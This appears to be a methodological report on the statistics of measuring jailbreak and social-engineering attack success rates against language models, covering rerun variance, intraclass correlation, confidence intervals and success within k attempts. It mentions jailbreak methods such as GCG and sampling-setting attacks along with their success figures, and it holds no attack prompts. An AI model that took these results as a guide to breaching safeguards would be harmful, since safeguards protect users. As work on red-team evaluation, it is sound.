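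To check stability, He and colleagues ran three targets three times each on two small parts of the 320-task benchmark. In the "Social" tasks the agent can verify the attacker's story, while in the "Agent Expense" tasks accomplices falsely confirm it. The last column below is reconstructed from the published means and standard deviations. It lists the smallest whole numbers of successes that reproduce them, in no particular order.

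| Target | Tasks | Mean success rate | Standard deviation | Successes that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Social | 13.3% | 5.8 | 1, 1, 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | Agent Expense | 33.3% | 0.0 | 2, 2, 2 of 6 |
| GLM-5 | Social | 13.3% | 5.8 | 1, 1, 2 of 10 |
| GLM-5 | Agent Expense | 11.1% | 9.6 | 0, 1, 1 of 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Social | 53.3% | 11.5 | 4, 6, 6 of 10 |
| Qwen3-8B | Agent Expense | 38.9% | 9.6 | 2, 2, 3 of 6 |

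The benchmark has five tasks for each combination of domain, difficulty level and language, which makes ten tasks per domain and difficulty level across its two languages. This is consistent with the figure of ten in the Social rows. The figure of six for the Agent Expense runs doesn't match anything in the design, and the reason for it is unclear.

If the reconstruction is right, one task accounts for the whole standard deviation in four of the six rows. A single changed outcome in one of three runs gives a standard deviation of 5.8 points with ten tasks and 9.6 with six, the smallest nonzero values possible. Only Qwen3-8B on the Social tasks varied by as many as two tasks.

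He and colleagues argue that results over all 320 tasks are stable even though results on single tasks vary. This is probably true, but it can't be confirmed from the table because they didn't repeat the full benchmark.

Three runs also give a very poor estimate of the standard deviation itself. Let s be the standard deviation of n observed runs and σ the true one. If the results scatter normally, (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, and the 95% interval for σ runs

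from s × √((n − 1) / χ²₀.₉₇₅) to s × √((n − 1) / χ²₀.₀₂₅)

where the two χ² values are the points with 97.5% and 2.5% of the distribution below them. For three runs they are 7.38 and 0.051, so the interval goes from about 0.5 to 6.3 times the observed value. The strict success rates of Shen and colleagues would then be consistent with a true standard deviation anywhere from 3 to 40 points. With five runs the interval narrows to between 0.6 and 2.9 times the observed value, and with ten to between 0.7 and 1.8 times.

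For GPT-5.4 on the Agent Expense tasks, the observed value is zero and the formula gives an interval from zero to zero. That interval isn't credible, because counts out of six aren't normally distributed and three equal results don't show that a fourth would match them.

Three runs per setting are more informative when a study averages over many settings. *S1-Evo* (2026), which attacks decision-making models, repeats 48 combinations of attack and benchmark three times each. The standard deviation of the success rate averages 1.1 points and never exceeds 2.5. Each of the 48 standard deviations is as uncertain as one from He and colleagues, but their average is fairly reliable. They are much smaller than He and colleagues' values, probably because the test sets are larger.

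### Error bars that describe something else

Other papers on automated attacks report error bars that could be mistaken for run-to-run variation. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (2026), a study of multi-turn attackers that remember failed attempts, shades its success curves with the standard error across tasks. This mainly indicates how the result might change with a different selection of goals, and doesn't show how much a second run on the same goals would differ.

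*Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) comes closer to a rerun. It uses PAIR-style searches, and each seed ends with a different "best attack". The paper estimates what a repeat of the study would give by simulating 10,000 repeats, resampling both the completed searches and the 60 test items for each task. This covers both sources of variation and requires no new searches, but the resulting intervals can't account for a rare, very strong attack that none of the completed searches found.

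Anthropic's Bloom is a tool that writes its own test scenarios for misaligned behaviour. For each model and behaviour, Anthropic uses it to generate three separate suites of 100 conversations and reports the standard deviation between suites. That figure should usually be larger than the spread between reruns of a fixed suite, because the scenarios change as well as the replies. It is useful for judging how much a result depends on the particular suite, but it isn't comparable with the seed spread of Monteuuis and colleagues.

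### How often a target changes its answer without an attacker

Some of the variation comes from the target alone. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests directly to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, trying each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge sorted the replies into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one kind of reply.

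Those figures mix changes of seed with changes of temperature. When only the seed varied, 4.9% to 12.0% of requests flipped at temperature 0, and 12.6% to 23.6% at temperature 1. Temperature affected Llama 3.1 8B the most, raising its flip rate from 5.1% to 23.6%.

A flip rate also depends on how many replies the tester collects. A request with a 5% chance of an unusual reply shows a flip in 23% of tests with five replies and in 64% of tests with 20. The pooled figures combine more replies, so they are bound to be higher than those for a single temperature, even for an equally steady model.

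Some flips seem to come more from how replies are labelled than from changes in the replies themselves. The average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial answers as compliance, and to 11.4% when Larsen counted them as refusals. Larsen also kept only the replies on which two judges agreed, which reduced the flip rate from 26.8% to 17.5%. On that basis, at least two-thirds of the flips come from real changes in the replies. That share may be too low, because judges are most likely to disagree about borderline replies, and a model that varies between complying and refusing produces more of those.

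The frequency of flips varied widely by topic. Of 112 requests that mentioned copyright, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies had the same label. None of the 15 self-harm requests were unstable. Larsen attributes this to the models having no clear line on copyright, which seems plausible. A goal set full of borderline requests will give noisier results than an equally large set of requests that the target nearly always refuses.

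An attacker agent could increase this variation, because its own messages add randomness. It could also reduce it by steering the conversation towards whatever the target seems willing to discuss, which may turn an occasional slip into a regular one. Larsen's results don't show which effect is stronger, because each test was a single request with no follow-up.

### Steady totals and unsteady goals

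The best data on repeated runs come from agents that write or break software. Researchers have rerun these agents on large task sets and can check success automatically. The exact numbers from these runs may not carry over to attackers.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* has the most runs, with ten for each of 12 combinations of model, temperature and surrounding program, on 500 programming tasks. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. The standard deviation was at least as high at temperature 0 as at the model's usual temperature in all six pairs of settings, and higher in some.

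Results on individual tasks varied much more than overall scores. DeepSWE-preview, run with the program it trained on, solved 34.4% of tasks on average, and its ten scores ranged from 31.6% to 37.0%. It solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five, so its results were mixed on 37.4% of tasks. For Devstral 2, a stronger model run with a simpler program, results were mixed on 27.1% of tasks.

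In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with an agent that receives a security fix for the Linux kernel and has to trigger the original bug. In two runs with the same setup on the same 100 bugs, the agent succeeded on 56 and 52. It triggered 45 bugs in both runs, 11 only in the first and 7 only in the second, so the outcome changed for 18 bugs, while the total changed by only 4.

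The gains and losses partly cancel. If each of 18 changes is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the totals will typically differ by roughly √18, or about 4. A test ten times as large would have about 180 changes but a typical difference of only about 13, or 1.3% of the tasks instead of 4%.

*WatchPoint* (2026) tests web-development agents at temperature 0. In one pair of runs on 980 tasks in 50 projects, 113 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail. Because opposite changes mostly cancel, this should shift the overall score by only about one point. The changes had less chance to cancel within a single project, which has about 20 tasks. One project went from 30% to 0% and another from 0% to 25%. With a second model, one project fell from 60% to 25%. Someone who tested an agent on a single project could easily have mistaken any of these differences for a real change.

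Total scores also vary less between runs when many tasks have the same outcome every time. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports two sessions in which a small coding agent made four attempts at each of the same 128 tasks. The agent succeeded in 103 of 512 attempts in one session and 97 in the other. Across all eight attempts, it never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10, so only the other 35 could add noise. The paper estimates the standard deviation of a session's score at 1.0 percentage points. Treating all 512 attempts as equally uncertain would have given 1.75.

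Attackers seem to show the same pattern, though there is less evidence. *MobileCybench* (2026) gave each combination of agent, mobile app and level of access two independent attempts at breaking into the app. The agent triggered a vulnerability at least once in 77 of these combinations, but did so both times in only 47. A deterministic program scored the attempts, so the mixed results in the other 30 reflect real differences between attempts. When an agent succeeded twice, it nearly always found the same weakness. The partial overlap between seeds in the jailbreak search from *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* also fits this pattern.

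If a developer fixes a model, reruns the attacker once and finds that it no longer achieves a certain goal, that is weak evidence that the fix worked. In the kernel study, 11 of the 56 successes disappeared in the second run although nobody had changed anything.

### When rankings hold

Rankings usually stay the same on a rerun when the gaps are large. In tests by Monteuuis and colleagues, attacks ranked in the same order across seeds. In some comparisons in *S1-Evo*, the leading attack is ahead by 19 to 43 points, more than ten times the standard deviation between its runs. Differences between attacker models can be even larger. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), the rate of full success ranged from 25% to 85% depending on the model.

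Close rankings are less reliable than large gaps. On the Chinese half of the social-engineering benchmark, GPT-6 had the lowest attack success rate, at 16.9%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 18.1%. That is a difference of 27 versus 29 successes in 160 tasks, so a second run might well reverse the order, although it would be unlikely to bring either model near Qwen3-8B's 84.3%.

A ranking can also repeat perfectly and still depend on a choice that every run shares. He and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was far more resistant than Gemini 3.1 in Chinese, with attack success rates of 18.1% for GPT-5.4 and 52.5% for Gemini 3.1. In English, the rates were 43.1% and 38.8%. Chance could explain the four-point gap in English, but not why GPT-5.4's 34-point lead disappeared. The choice of judge can have a similar effect. When Zhang and colleagues counted a jailbreak only if three different judges agreed, success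 rates fell most for attacks that normally use more permissive judges and changed less for Crescendo and X-Teaming. Rerunning any of these tests in only one language or with only one judge would have produced the same ranking without showing that it depended on that choice.

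## How many conversations one success rate needs

Suppose an attacker succeeds on 20 of 50 goals in a single run, a rate of 40%. How many more conversations the tester needs depends on how the tester will use that rate. The tester may want to predict the result of another run on the same 50 goals, or to estimate the success rate across all goals of that kind, most of which nobody has written down.

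In a February 2026 report, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drew the same distinction for AI benchmarks. It calls performance on the fixed questions *benchmark accuracy* and performance across the broader universe of similar questions *generalized accuracy*. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because generalized accuracy carries extra uncertainty from the choice of questions.

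### The variance formula

Suppose a tester holds m conversations on each of n goals, and goal i has success probability pᵢ. The uncertainty in the average success rate builds up as follows:

- One conversation on goal i counts as 1 or 0, and its variance is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). This is zero if the outcome never changes and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when success and failure are equally likely.
- The average of m independent conversations on that goal has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/m.
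- Let W be the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the goals, called the *within-goal variance*. The average over all n goals then varies between reruns with variance W/(nm).
- Another selection of n goals would have a different average pᵢ. Let B be the variance of pᵢ from goal to goal, called the *between-goal variance*. The selection of goals then contributes B/n.

The variance for a rerun on the same goals is therefore W/(nm), and the variance for the wider population of goals is

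B/n + W/(nm)

The two parts add up because the luck of individual conversations averages out to zero whichever goals the tester picks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the same formula for ordinary question-and-answer tests. For yes-or-no outcomes, B + W equals μ(1 − μ), where μ is the overall success rate.

Suppose that a quarter of all goals of some kind never succeed, half succeed 40% of the time and a quarter succeed 80% of the time. The mean success rate is 0.40, the between-goal variance is 0.08 and the within-goal variance is 0.16. The table gives the standard deviation for a rerun and the standard error for the wider population, both in percentage points.

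| Goals × conversations each | Total conversations | Rerun on the same goals | All goals of that kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 1 | 50 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| 50 × 4 | 200 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| 50 × 5 | 250 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| 50 × 8 | 400 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 50 × 20 | 1,000 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| 200 × 1 | 200 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 400 × 1 | 400 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

About two-thirds of estimates fall within one standard deviation of the true value and about 95% within two. The rerun column gives the distance from the long-run average on those goals. The difference between two single runs on the 50 goals has a larger standard deviation, 8.0 points, because both runs vary.

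The rerun figure depends only on the total number of conversations. Reducing it to 2 points takes 0.16/0.02² = 400 conversations, or eight on each of the 50 goals. The figure for the wider population falls much more slowly, from 6.9 to 4.7 to 4.2 points as m, the number of conversations per goal, rises from 1 to 5 to 20. With 50 goals, it cannot fall below 4.0 points, however many times each goal is repeated. Running 200 goals once each reduces it to 3.5 points.

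In Miller's example, which is very close to this one, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance for the wider population by a third, and asking it four times cuts it by half. Repetition can't cut it by more than two-thirds.

The wider population may be a short list, as when a tester tries 50 of JailbreakBench's 100 behaviours and only wants the rate for all 100. The B/n term is then multiplied by 1 − n/N, where N is the length of the list. In the example with five conversations per goal, the standard error would be 3.8 points instead of 4.7. If the tester uses all 100 behaviours, the term disappears and only the rerun variance is left. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) checked predictions of this kind against real benchmark results and found that leaving out such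 corrections caused errors of 13% to 35%.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove within-goal variance, because this may turn it into between-goal variance, which repeats can't reduce. Suppose, as a simplification, that every goal in the example always had its more likely outcome. The quarter of goals that succeeded 80% of the time would always succeed, and the rest would always fail. Every rerun would give the same success rate, but it would be 25% instead of 40%. With 50 goals, the standard error for the wider population would be 6.1 points, however often the tester repeated them.

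### The intraclass correlation

The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between goals:

ρ = B / (B + W)

In the example, ρ is 0.08/0.24, or one third. It is also the correlation between the outcomes of two conversations on the same goal. ρ would be 0 if every goal had the same success probability, and 1 if each goal either always succeeded or always failed, in which case a second conversation on a goal would add no information.

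This is why 250 conversations on 50 goals are not 250 independent observations of the wider population. After a goal has failed four times, a fifth failure on it is not very surprising and says little about other goals. The number of independent conversations that would give the same precision is

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

This comes to 107 for the 250 conversations and only 136 for 1,000 conversations on the same goals. The limit is n/ρ, which is 150 here. Survey statisticians call the denominator the *design effect*.

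*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured the intraclass correlation for agents that answer questions using tools, mostly with 64 attempts per question. The correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. The lowest value came from GPT-4o with web search on the hardest level of GAIA, a set of research and reasoning tasks.

There is less evidence for attackers. In the jailbreak search with three random seeds, the lists of goals breached had an average correlation of 0.62 between seeds, which is an estimate of ρ for whole searches. The coding agent that made eight attempts at each of 128 tasks gives about 0.67 by the same reasoning. The example's value of one third may therefore be low. At ρ = 0.62 and a 40% success rate, a single run on 50 goals would have a rerun standard deviation of 4.3 points instead of 5.7. Repeats would help even less in estimating the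 rate for the wider population of goals, because the standard deviation that remains however many repeats are run would be 5.5 points instead of 4.0.

Two tests with the same average score can have quite different intraclass correlations. NIST gives the example of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. Results on word problems about tables varied more from question to question but were more consistent when the same question was repeated. Results on problems about the validity of logical statements varied less between questions and more between repeats, so a tester would gain more from repeating the logic questions.

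An accuracy improvement can be trustworthy even if the intraclass correlation doesn't rise. Mustahsan and colleagues argue that it must, because they also treat the correlation as a measure of quality and rate values below 0.5 as poor. But an attacker that always reaches half its goals and never reaches the others has a correlation of 1, while a plainly stronger attacker that reaches each goal 90% of the time has a correlation of 0. In their own results on FRAMES, a set of questions that require several documents, GPT-5 with search had the lowest correlation and the highest accuracy. It scored 77%, against 38% for GPT-4o without search, and that gap is too large to be chance over 50 questions with 64 attempts each.

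The correlation in the formula above has to measure differences between goals. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) ran coding agents on scientific tasks in 432 configurations, five times each. Among genuine attempts, about 54% of the variance in scores was between runs of the same configuration. The other 46% was between configurations, not between goals, so a tester can't use these figures in the formula.

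### Putting an interval around the rate

The most common mistake is to treat all nm conversations as independent. For 250 conversations at a 40% success rate, this gives a standard error of 3.1 points, which is larger than the rerun standard deviation of 2.5 and smaller than the 4.7 points for the wider population. A 95% interval calculated from it would contain the wider population's rate only about 80% of the time. Running more conversations on the same 50 goals would make the interval more misleading, with coverage falling to about 53% at 1,000 conversations.

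Monteuuis and colleagues make this mistake by computing their intervals from the number of prompts times the number of seeds, as if each combination were a new prompt. If the intraclass correlation is one third, the 13-point margin for ten prompts and five seeds should be about 20 points. Mustahsan and colleagues print a similar formula, which would give GPT-5 a margin of 1.5 points on FRAMES. However, they report a margin of 8.5 points, which fits a calculation from each question's average.

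To calculate the standard error, the tester finds the share of successful conversations for each goal, takes the standard deviation of these shares across goals and divides it by √n. The result covers both parts of the variance for the wider population, so the tester doesn't have to estimate B and W separately.

With one conversation per goal, the *Wilson interval* is a good choice. If p̂ is the observed rate, n the number of goals and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

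[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For 20 successes on 50 goals, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 27.6% to 53.8%. The usual normal approximation, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives 26.4% to 53.6%, so the two differ little in the middle of the range. Near 0% the normal interval is unreliable, and with no successes it has zero width. When there are several conversations per goal, the tester can replace n in Wilson's formula with the effective number of conversations. The 250 conversations in the example count as 107, which gives an interval from 31% to 49%.

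Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using the normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated tests with true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. They recommend either Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one, which takes the middle 95% of a beta distribution with parameters 1 + successes and 1 + failures.

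Miller recommends the normal approximation for tests with many questions, so the disagreement is mostly about small tests. Wilson's interval takes no extra effort, so a tester may as well use it. But a fall in coverage from 95% to 92.5% is minor compared with the fall to 80% or 53% from treating repeats as independent, so a tester who fixes only one of these problems should fix the treatment of repeats.

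### Resampling by goal

*Resampling*, or the bootstrap, estimates the uncertainty by computer. To resample by goal, the program draws 50 goals at random from the 50 tested, with repeats allowed, and computes the success rate, including all of a goal's conversations each time it is drawn. It repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of these rates is an approximate interval for the success rate across the wider population of goals.

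The tester doesn't need to resample the conversations within each goal as well. The observed share for a goal already includes the random variation between its conversations, and resampling them would count that variation twice. For the rerun question, the tester could keep the goals fixed and resample only the conversations, but with m conversations per goal this gives only (m − 1)/m of the true variance, which is half with two conversations per goal and zero with one. Computing W/(nm) directly is easier and more accurate.

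Goals can also come in groups, such as ten rewordings of one harmful request. Qiu shows the effect of grouping with GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with many variants of each template. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when there were ten variants of each of ten templates. Intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates and 51% of the time with ten.

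The natural fix is to resample whole groups, but this requires enough groups. In Qiu's tests, it gave 97% coverage with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with ten. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, coverage was 53% when all the tasks came from two software projects and 0% when they came from one, because a single group contains no information about how groups differ. Multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of a design effect estimated from other data restored coverage to between 93% and 98%, but the same correction failed for success within 16 attempts.

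Keeping the mix of goals constant also helps. When Qiu let the mix of subjects and difficulty levels in a mathematics test change from one draw to the next, ordinary 95% intervals had 58% coverage, compared with 99% when the mix was fixed. A tester who draws new goals for each test can keep the mix constant by taking a set number from each category of harm.

*Generalized linear mixed models* are another option. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full publication behind NIST's summary, uses them to estimate each question's difficulty along with the overall score. In a simple version, the log-odds of success on goal i are a + uᵢ, where a is a common level and the uᵢ follow a bell curve. On NIST's data, these models gave similar averages with narrower intervals, but they require more assumptions. The bell curve could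 be a poor assumption for attackers, because a target may refuse a large share of the goals every time.

### Choosing the number of goals and repeats

A tester can plan a measurement in six steps:

1. Decide whether the result is about these goals or about goals of this kind, and how large an error is acceptable.
2. Run a pilot with the final configuration, for example four conversations on each of 20 goals. Qiu recommends at least 15 groups. With six, the predicted increase in standard deviation was off by anything from −38% to +20%, and with 15 by −11% to +16%. Each of Qiu's groups was an original question with the templates and variants made from it, so for goals this is only a rough guide.
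3. Estimate W and B. If goal i succeeded in a share sᵢ of its m pilot conversations, W is approximately the average of sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) × m/(m − 1), and B is approximately the variance of the sᵢ minus W/m.
4. Choose n and m to meet the target within the budget.
5. Hold all the planned conversations without changing the configuration.
6. Recompute W and B from the full results, and check whether complete runs vary as much as the formula predicts.

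The library's five code words are too few for a real pilot, but they illustrate the calculation. Their success shares were 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0 and 0. The within-word variance W is 0.117 and the variance of the shares is 0.175, so the between-word variance B is 0.175 − 0.117/4 = 0.146. The intraclass correlation is therefore 0.56, and the success rate from a single run over the five words should have a rerun standard deviation of about 15 percentage points.

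Step 3 subtracts W/m because luck makes goals look more different than they are. Mustahsan and colleagues omit this step. They report that the intraclass correlation needs 8 to 16 attempts per question to stabilize, or at least 32 on hard tasks. For GPT-4o on GAIA's easiest level, their estimate falls from 0.65 with two attempts to 0.61 with four, 0.59 with eight and 0.57 with 16. Omitting the subtraction would by itself produce 0.64, 0.60, 0.58 and 0.57. Most of the fall is therefore due to a bias that a tester can remove with one line of arithmetic. An estimate from few attempts is still noisy, but it needn't be systematically too high.

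If conversations are the only expense, the most precise estimate for the wider population of goals comes from running one conversation on each of as many goals as possible. For a fixed total number of conversations, W/(nm) stays the same and B/n falls as n rises. Mustahsan and colleagues make the same argument. However, with only one conversation per goal, the tester can't estimate W, and so can't say how much the result would change on a rerun. In the example, running 100 goals twice each gives a standard error of 4.0 points, compared with 3.5 for running 200 goals once each. The larger error seems worth accepting to be able to estimate both.

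Good goals also take time to write and check. If each new goal costs g and each conversation costs c, the variance for a given budget is smallest at

m = √( (W/B) × (g/c) )

In the example W/B is 2, so if adding a goal uses as much of the budget as running eight conversations, the best m is 4. A budget equivalent to 1,200 conversations then covers 100 goals with four conversations each, and the standard error is 3.5 points. One conversation on each of 133 goals would give 4.2 points. Two on each of 120 goals or eight on each of 75 would give 3.7, so m only needs to be roughly right.

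A tester can sometimes use earlier results instead of running a pilot. Qiu's pilot on GSM-Symbolic needed 2,560 model calls, compared with 1,600 for the evaluation it was meant to plan, so it would be worthwhile only over several evaluations. On SWE-bench, results from three earlier systems predicted the increase in standard deviation for a typical new system with a median error of 1%. An attacker's past runs against other targets might also work, but the intraclass correlation depends on the target as well as the goals, so the tester should estimate it again afterwards. Without earlier data, a cautious tester would assume that W is 0.25, its maximum, and would then need 625 conversations instead of 400 for a rerun standard deviation of 2 points.

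For the check in step 6, the success rates of single runs on the example's 50 goals should have a standard deviation of 5.7 points. With five runs, the observed standard deviation could easily be between 2.0 and 9.4. If it is above 9.4, something is probably shifting the results on many goals at once, such as a plan that the attacker reuses throughout a run. More independent runs will average out such a shift, but more goals won't.

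### When to stop

The formulas assume that the results don't influence how many conversations the tester holds. Suppose the true success rate on the 50 goals is 40%, but a developer wants to report 35% or less. If the developer commits to eight runs, the chance of an average that low is about 0.6%.

Now suppose the developer checks the average after each run and stops as soon as it is 35% or less. The chance of reaching that result within eight runs rises to about 25%. Most of that comes from the first run, which has a 19% chance of being low enough. When the developer stops there, the reported rate averages about 32%. This bias arises even though every conversation is genuine and the configuration stays the same. Similarly, a researcher who introduces a new attack and stops testing when the success rate looks high will tend to overestimate it.

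The simplest protection is to write down n and m before the first counted run. A tester who doesn't trust the pilot can instead use a precision rule, such as continuing until the estimated rerun standard deviation is below 2 points, with at least five runs and at most 12. In the example, this rule would usually end the test after about eight runs. Without the minimum, a few runs with no successes would give an estimated standard deviation of zero and end the test at once.

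If the tester may stop early depending on the result, the intervals have to be wider. With eight planned checks, a 99.4% interval at each one keeps the chance that any of them misses the true rate to about 5%. Stopping only after complete runs gives every goal the same number of conversations. Repeating only the failed goals to save money is not valid, because the result is then closer to a rate of success within k conversations than to a per-conversation rate.

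### Reading the published advice

Published recommendations range from three repeats to 1,000 questions, partly because they answer different questions.

| Source | Advice | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Monteuuis and colleagues | At least 3 seeds | How can a tester reduce the effect of the seed on a success rate for fixed prompts? |
| *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* | At least 30 runs per model and target | How often does an attacker succeed against one fixed system, and are two attackers very different? |
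| Mustahsan and colleagues | 8 to 16 attempts per question, or 32 and more for hard tasks | When does their estimate of the intraclass correlation settle? |
| Qiu | A pilot with at least 15 groups | How much will grouped questions increase the uncertainty of a later test? |
| Miller | About 1,000 questions | Can a test detect a 3-point difference between two models? |

Three seeds reduce the rerun standard deviation by 42% compared with one, but its size also depends on the number of goals. With the example's within-goal variance and three seeds, it is 7.3 points on the ten prompts that Monteuuis and colleagues appear to have used, and 3.3 points on 50 goals. The standard error for the wider population would still be 5.2 points on 50 goals.

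The advice to use 30 runs comes from a study in which every run attacked the same deliberately vulnerable server, so it means 30 conversations on one goal. At a success rate near 50%, the Wilson interval extends about 17 points either way, which is narrow enough to distinguish an attacker that usually succeeds from one that rarely does. The result doesn't show how the attacker would perform on other servers. A tester who took the advice to mean 30 complete runs over 50 goals would hold 1,500 conversations. The rerun standard deviation would be 1.0 point, but the standard error for the wider population would be 4.1 points. A single run over 200 goals would reduce that standard error to 3.5 points with less than a seventh of the conversations.

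## Estimating rare successes and success within several conversations

The example of the two library chatbots showed that the average success rate doesn't determine success within k, the share of goals for which at least one of k conversations succeeds. If every goal has a success probability of 0.2 in each conversation, the attacker reaches 89% of the goals within ten conversations. If the attacker always succeeds at a fifth of the goals and never at the rest, the average is still 0.2, but it reaches only 20% of the goals, however many conversations it runs.

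For a given average success rate, success within k conversations is highest when all goals are equally hard. Differences between goals lower it because extra conversations are wasted on goals that the attacker would have reached anyway. In the last section's example, the attacker never reaches a quarter of the goals, reaches half of them in 40% of conversations, and reaches the remaining quarter in 80%. Its success within ten conversations is 75%, whereas applying the average of 40% to every goal would predict 99%.

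When tasks vary in difficulty, success in at least one of k attempts is less common than the average success rate would suggest, and success in all k is more common. Both effects are large in real data. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, DeepSWE-preview succeeded in 34.4% of its attempts at programming tasks. If all the tasks had been equally hard, it would have solved 88% of them at least once in five attempts and 0.5% all five times. It actually solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% all five times.

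### Sampling more replies to the same requests

An earlier study reported that changing the sampling settings of Llama 2 13B Chat succeeded on 89% of goals, compared with 31% for GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the request. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the two figures measure different things. For the 89% figure, the researchers sampled 392 replies per goal and kept the one that a scoring model rated most harmful, whereas for the 31% figure they sampled only one reply per goal. A request with a 1% chance of getting a harmful reply on each try has a 98% chance of getting at least one in 392 tries.

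Chouldechova and colleagues then separated the effect of the settings from that of the extra tries. They sent 100 harmful requests to the same model under 49 combinations of sampling settings, and sampled 49 replies to each request per combination. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose steadily as the settings allowed more randomness.

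This happened because randomness changed how the successes were spread over the requests. Many requests that had often succeeded now succeeded less often, while others that had almost never succeeded now did so occasionally. These changes cancel in the average but not in success within 49. Suppose that 20 of 100 requests always succeed and 80 never do. If the success rate of the first 20 drops to 80% and that of the other 80 rises to 5%, the average is still 20%, but success within 49 rises from 20% to 94%. The changes don't always cancel in the average, though. On the smaller 7B version of the model, the one-shot rate rose more clearly with temperature.

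The jailbreak comparison by Chu and colleagues gave each of 17 attack methods about 50 attempts per goal, but its baseline was a single reply to each unaltered request. In their other experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 attempts too. At temperature 2.0, Llama 2 7B Chat complied at least once with 83% of the 160 unaltered requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others had scored less than 60%.

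Different judges scored the 83% and 88% results, so the gap between them is weak evidence of a real difference. Some of the 160 requests were also harmless, and complying with those is not a failure. Still, the result is good evidence that an attack given 50 attempts should be compared with a baseline given the same number.

### Estimating success within k from recorded conversations

Suppose a tester records m independent conversations on a goal, and c of them succeed. For any k up to m, the estimators from the library example average over every set of k conversations from the m. They are unbiased because any k of the recorded conversations have the same distribution as k new ones.

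The estimate 1 − (1 − c/m)ᵏ, which puts the observed share c/m into the formula for success within k, is too low on average. For a goal with a success probability of 0.2 and ten recorded conversations, the true probability of success within ten is 89%, but this estimate averages 76%. The corresponding estimate for success in all k, (c/m)ᵏ, is too high on average. Neither error disappears when the tester adds more goals.

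Recording more than k conversations per goal makes the estimate more precise. Suppose each of 50 goals has a success probability of 0.1 per conversation, so the probability of success within ten conversations is 65%. The estimate's rerun standard deviation is 6.7 points with ten conversations per goal and 2.4 points with 50, if the tester averages over every possible choice of ten from the 50. Splitting the 50 into five separate blocks of ten and averaging the blocks would give 3.0 points. For the wider population of goals, the tester can again calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the goals' estimates by √n.

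### The best of several runs

Reporting the best run is different from reporting success within k. In the library example, the best of the four runs scored 40%, while the four runs together reached 60% of the words. The 60% is an estimate of success within four conversations. The best run's 40% overestimates the per-conversation rate, which was 35%, because it is the highest of four estimates.

The bias grows with the number of runs. With a true rate of 40% on the previous section's 50 goals, the best of three runs will average about 45%, the best of five 47% and the best of ten 49%. The bias is smaller in larger tests but still not negligible. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Qwen3-32B averaged 22.3% over ten runs of 500 tasks in one configuration at temperature 0, and its best run scored 25.2%.

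Choosing between versions of an attacker has the same effect. A tester who tries 20 equally good attacker prompts once each on those 50 goals should expect the best one to score about 51% instead of 40%. Chouldechova and colleagues give the published example of GPTFuzzer, which reports the success rate of its single best prompt template on the same requests used to develop the templates. Testers can avoid this inflation by choosing the winner on one set of results and reporting its rate from fresh runs, preferably on other goals.

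### False successes accumulate

If a judge wrongly marks 2% of refusals as successful attacks, a target that always refuses will appear to fail on 2% of goals when each is tried once. The false success rate rises when a goal counts as achieved if any of k attempts is marked successful. If the judge's errors are independent, the rate is 18% for ten single-reply attempts and 64% for 50. Multi-turn attacks raise it further if the judge scores every reply, since ten conversations of ten turns each require 100 verdicts, for a false success rate of 87%.

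Real errors probably accumulate more slowly, because they tend to concentrate on certain goals. A rule that misclassifies herons as code words will make that error repeatedly, but only on one goal. Judging the same reply more than once can also add false successes if the judge runs above temperature 0 and one harmful verdict is enough to count as a success.

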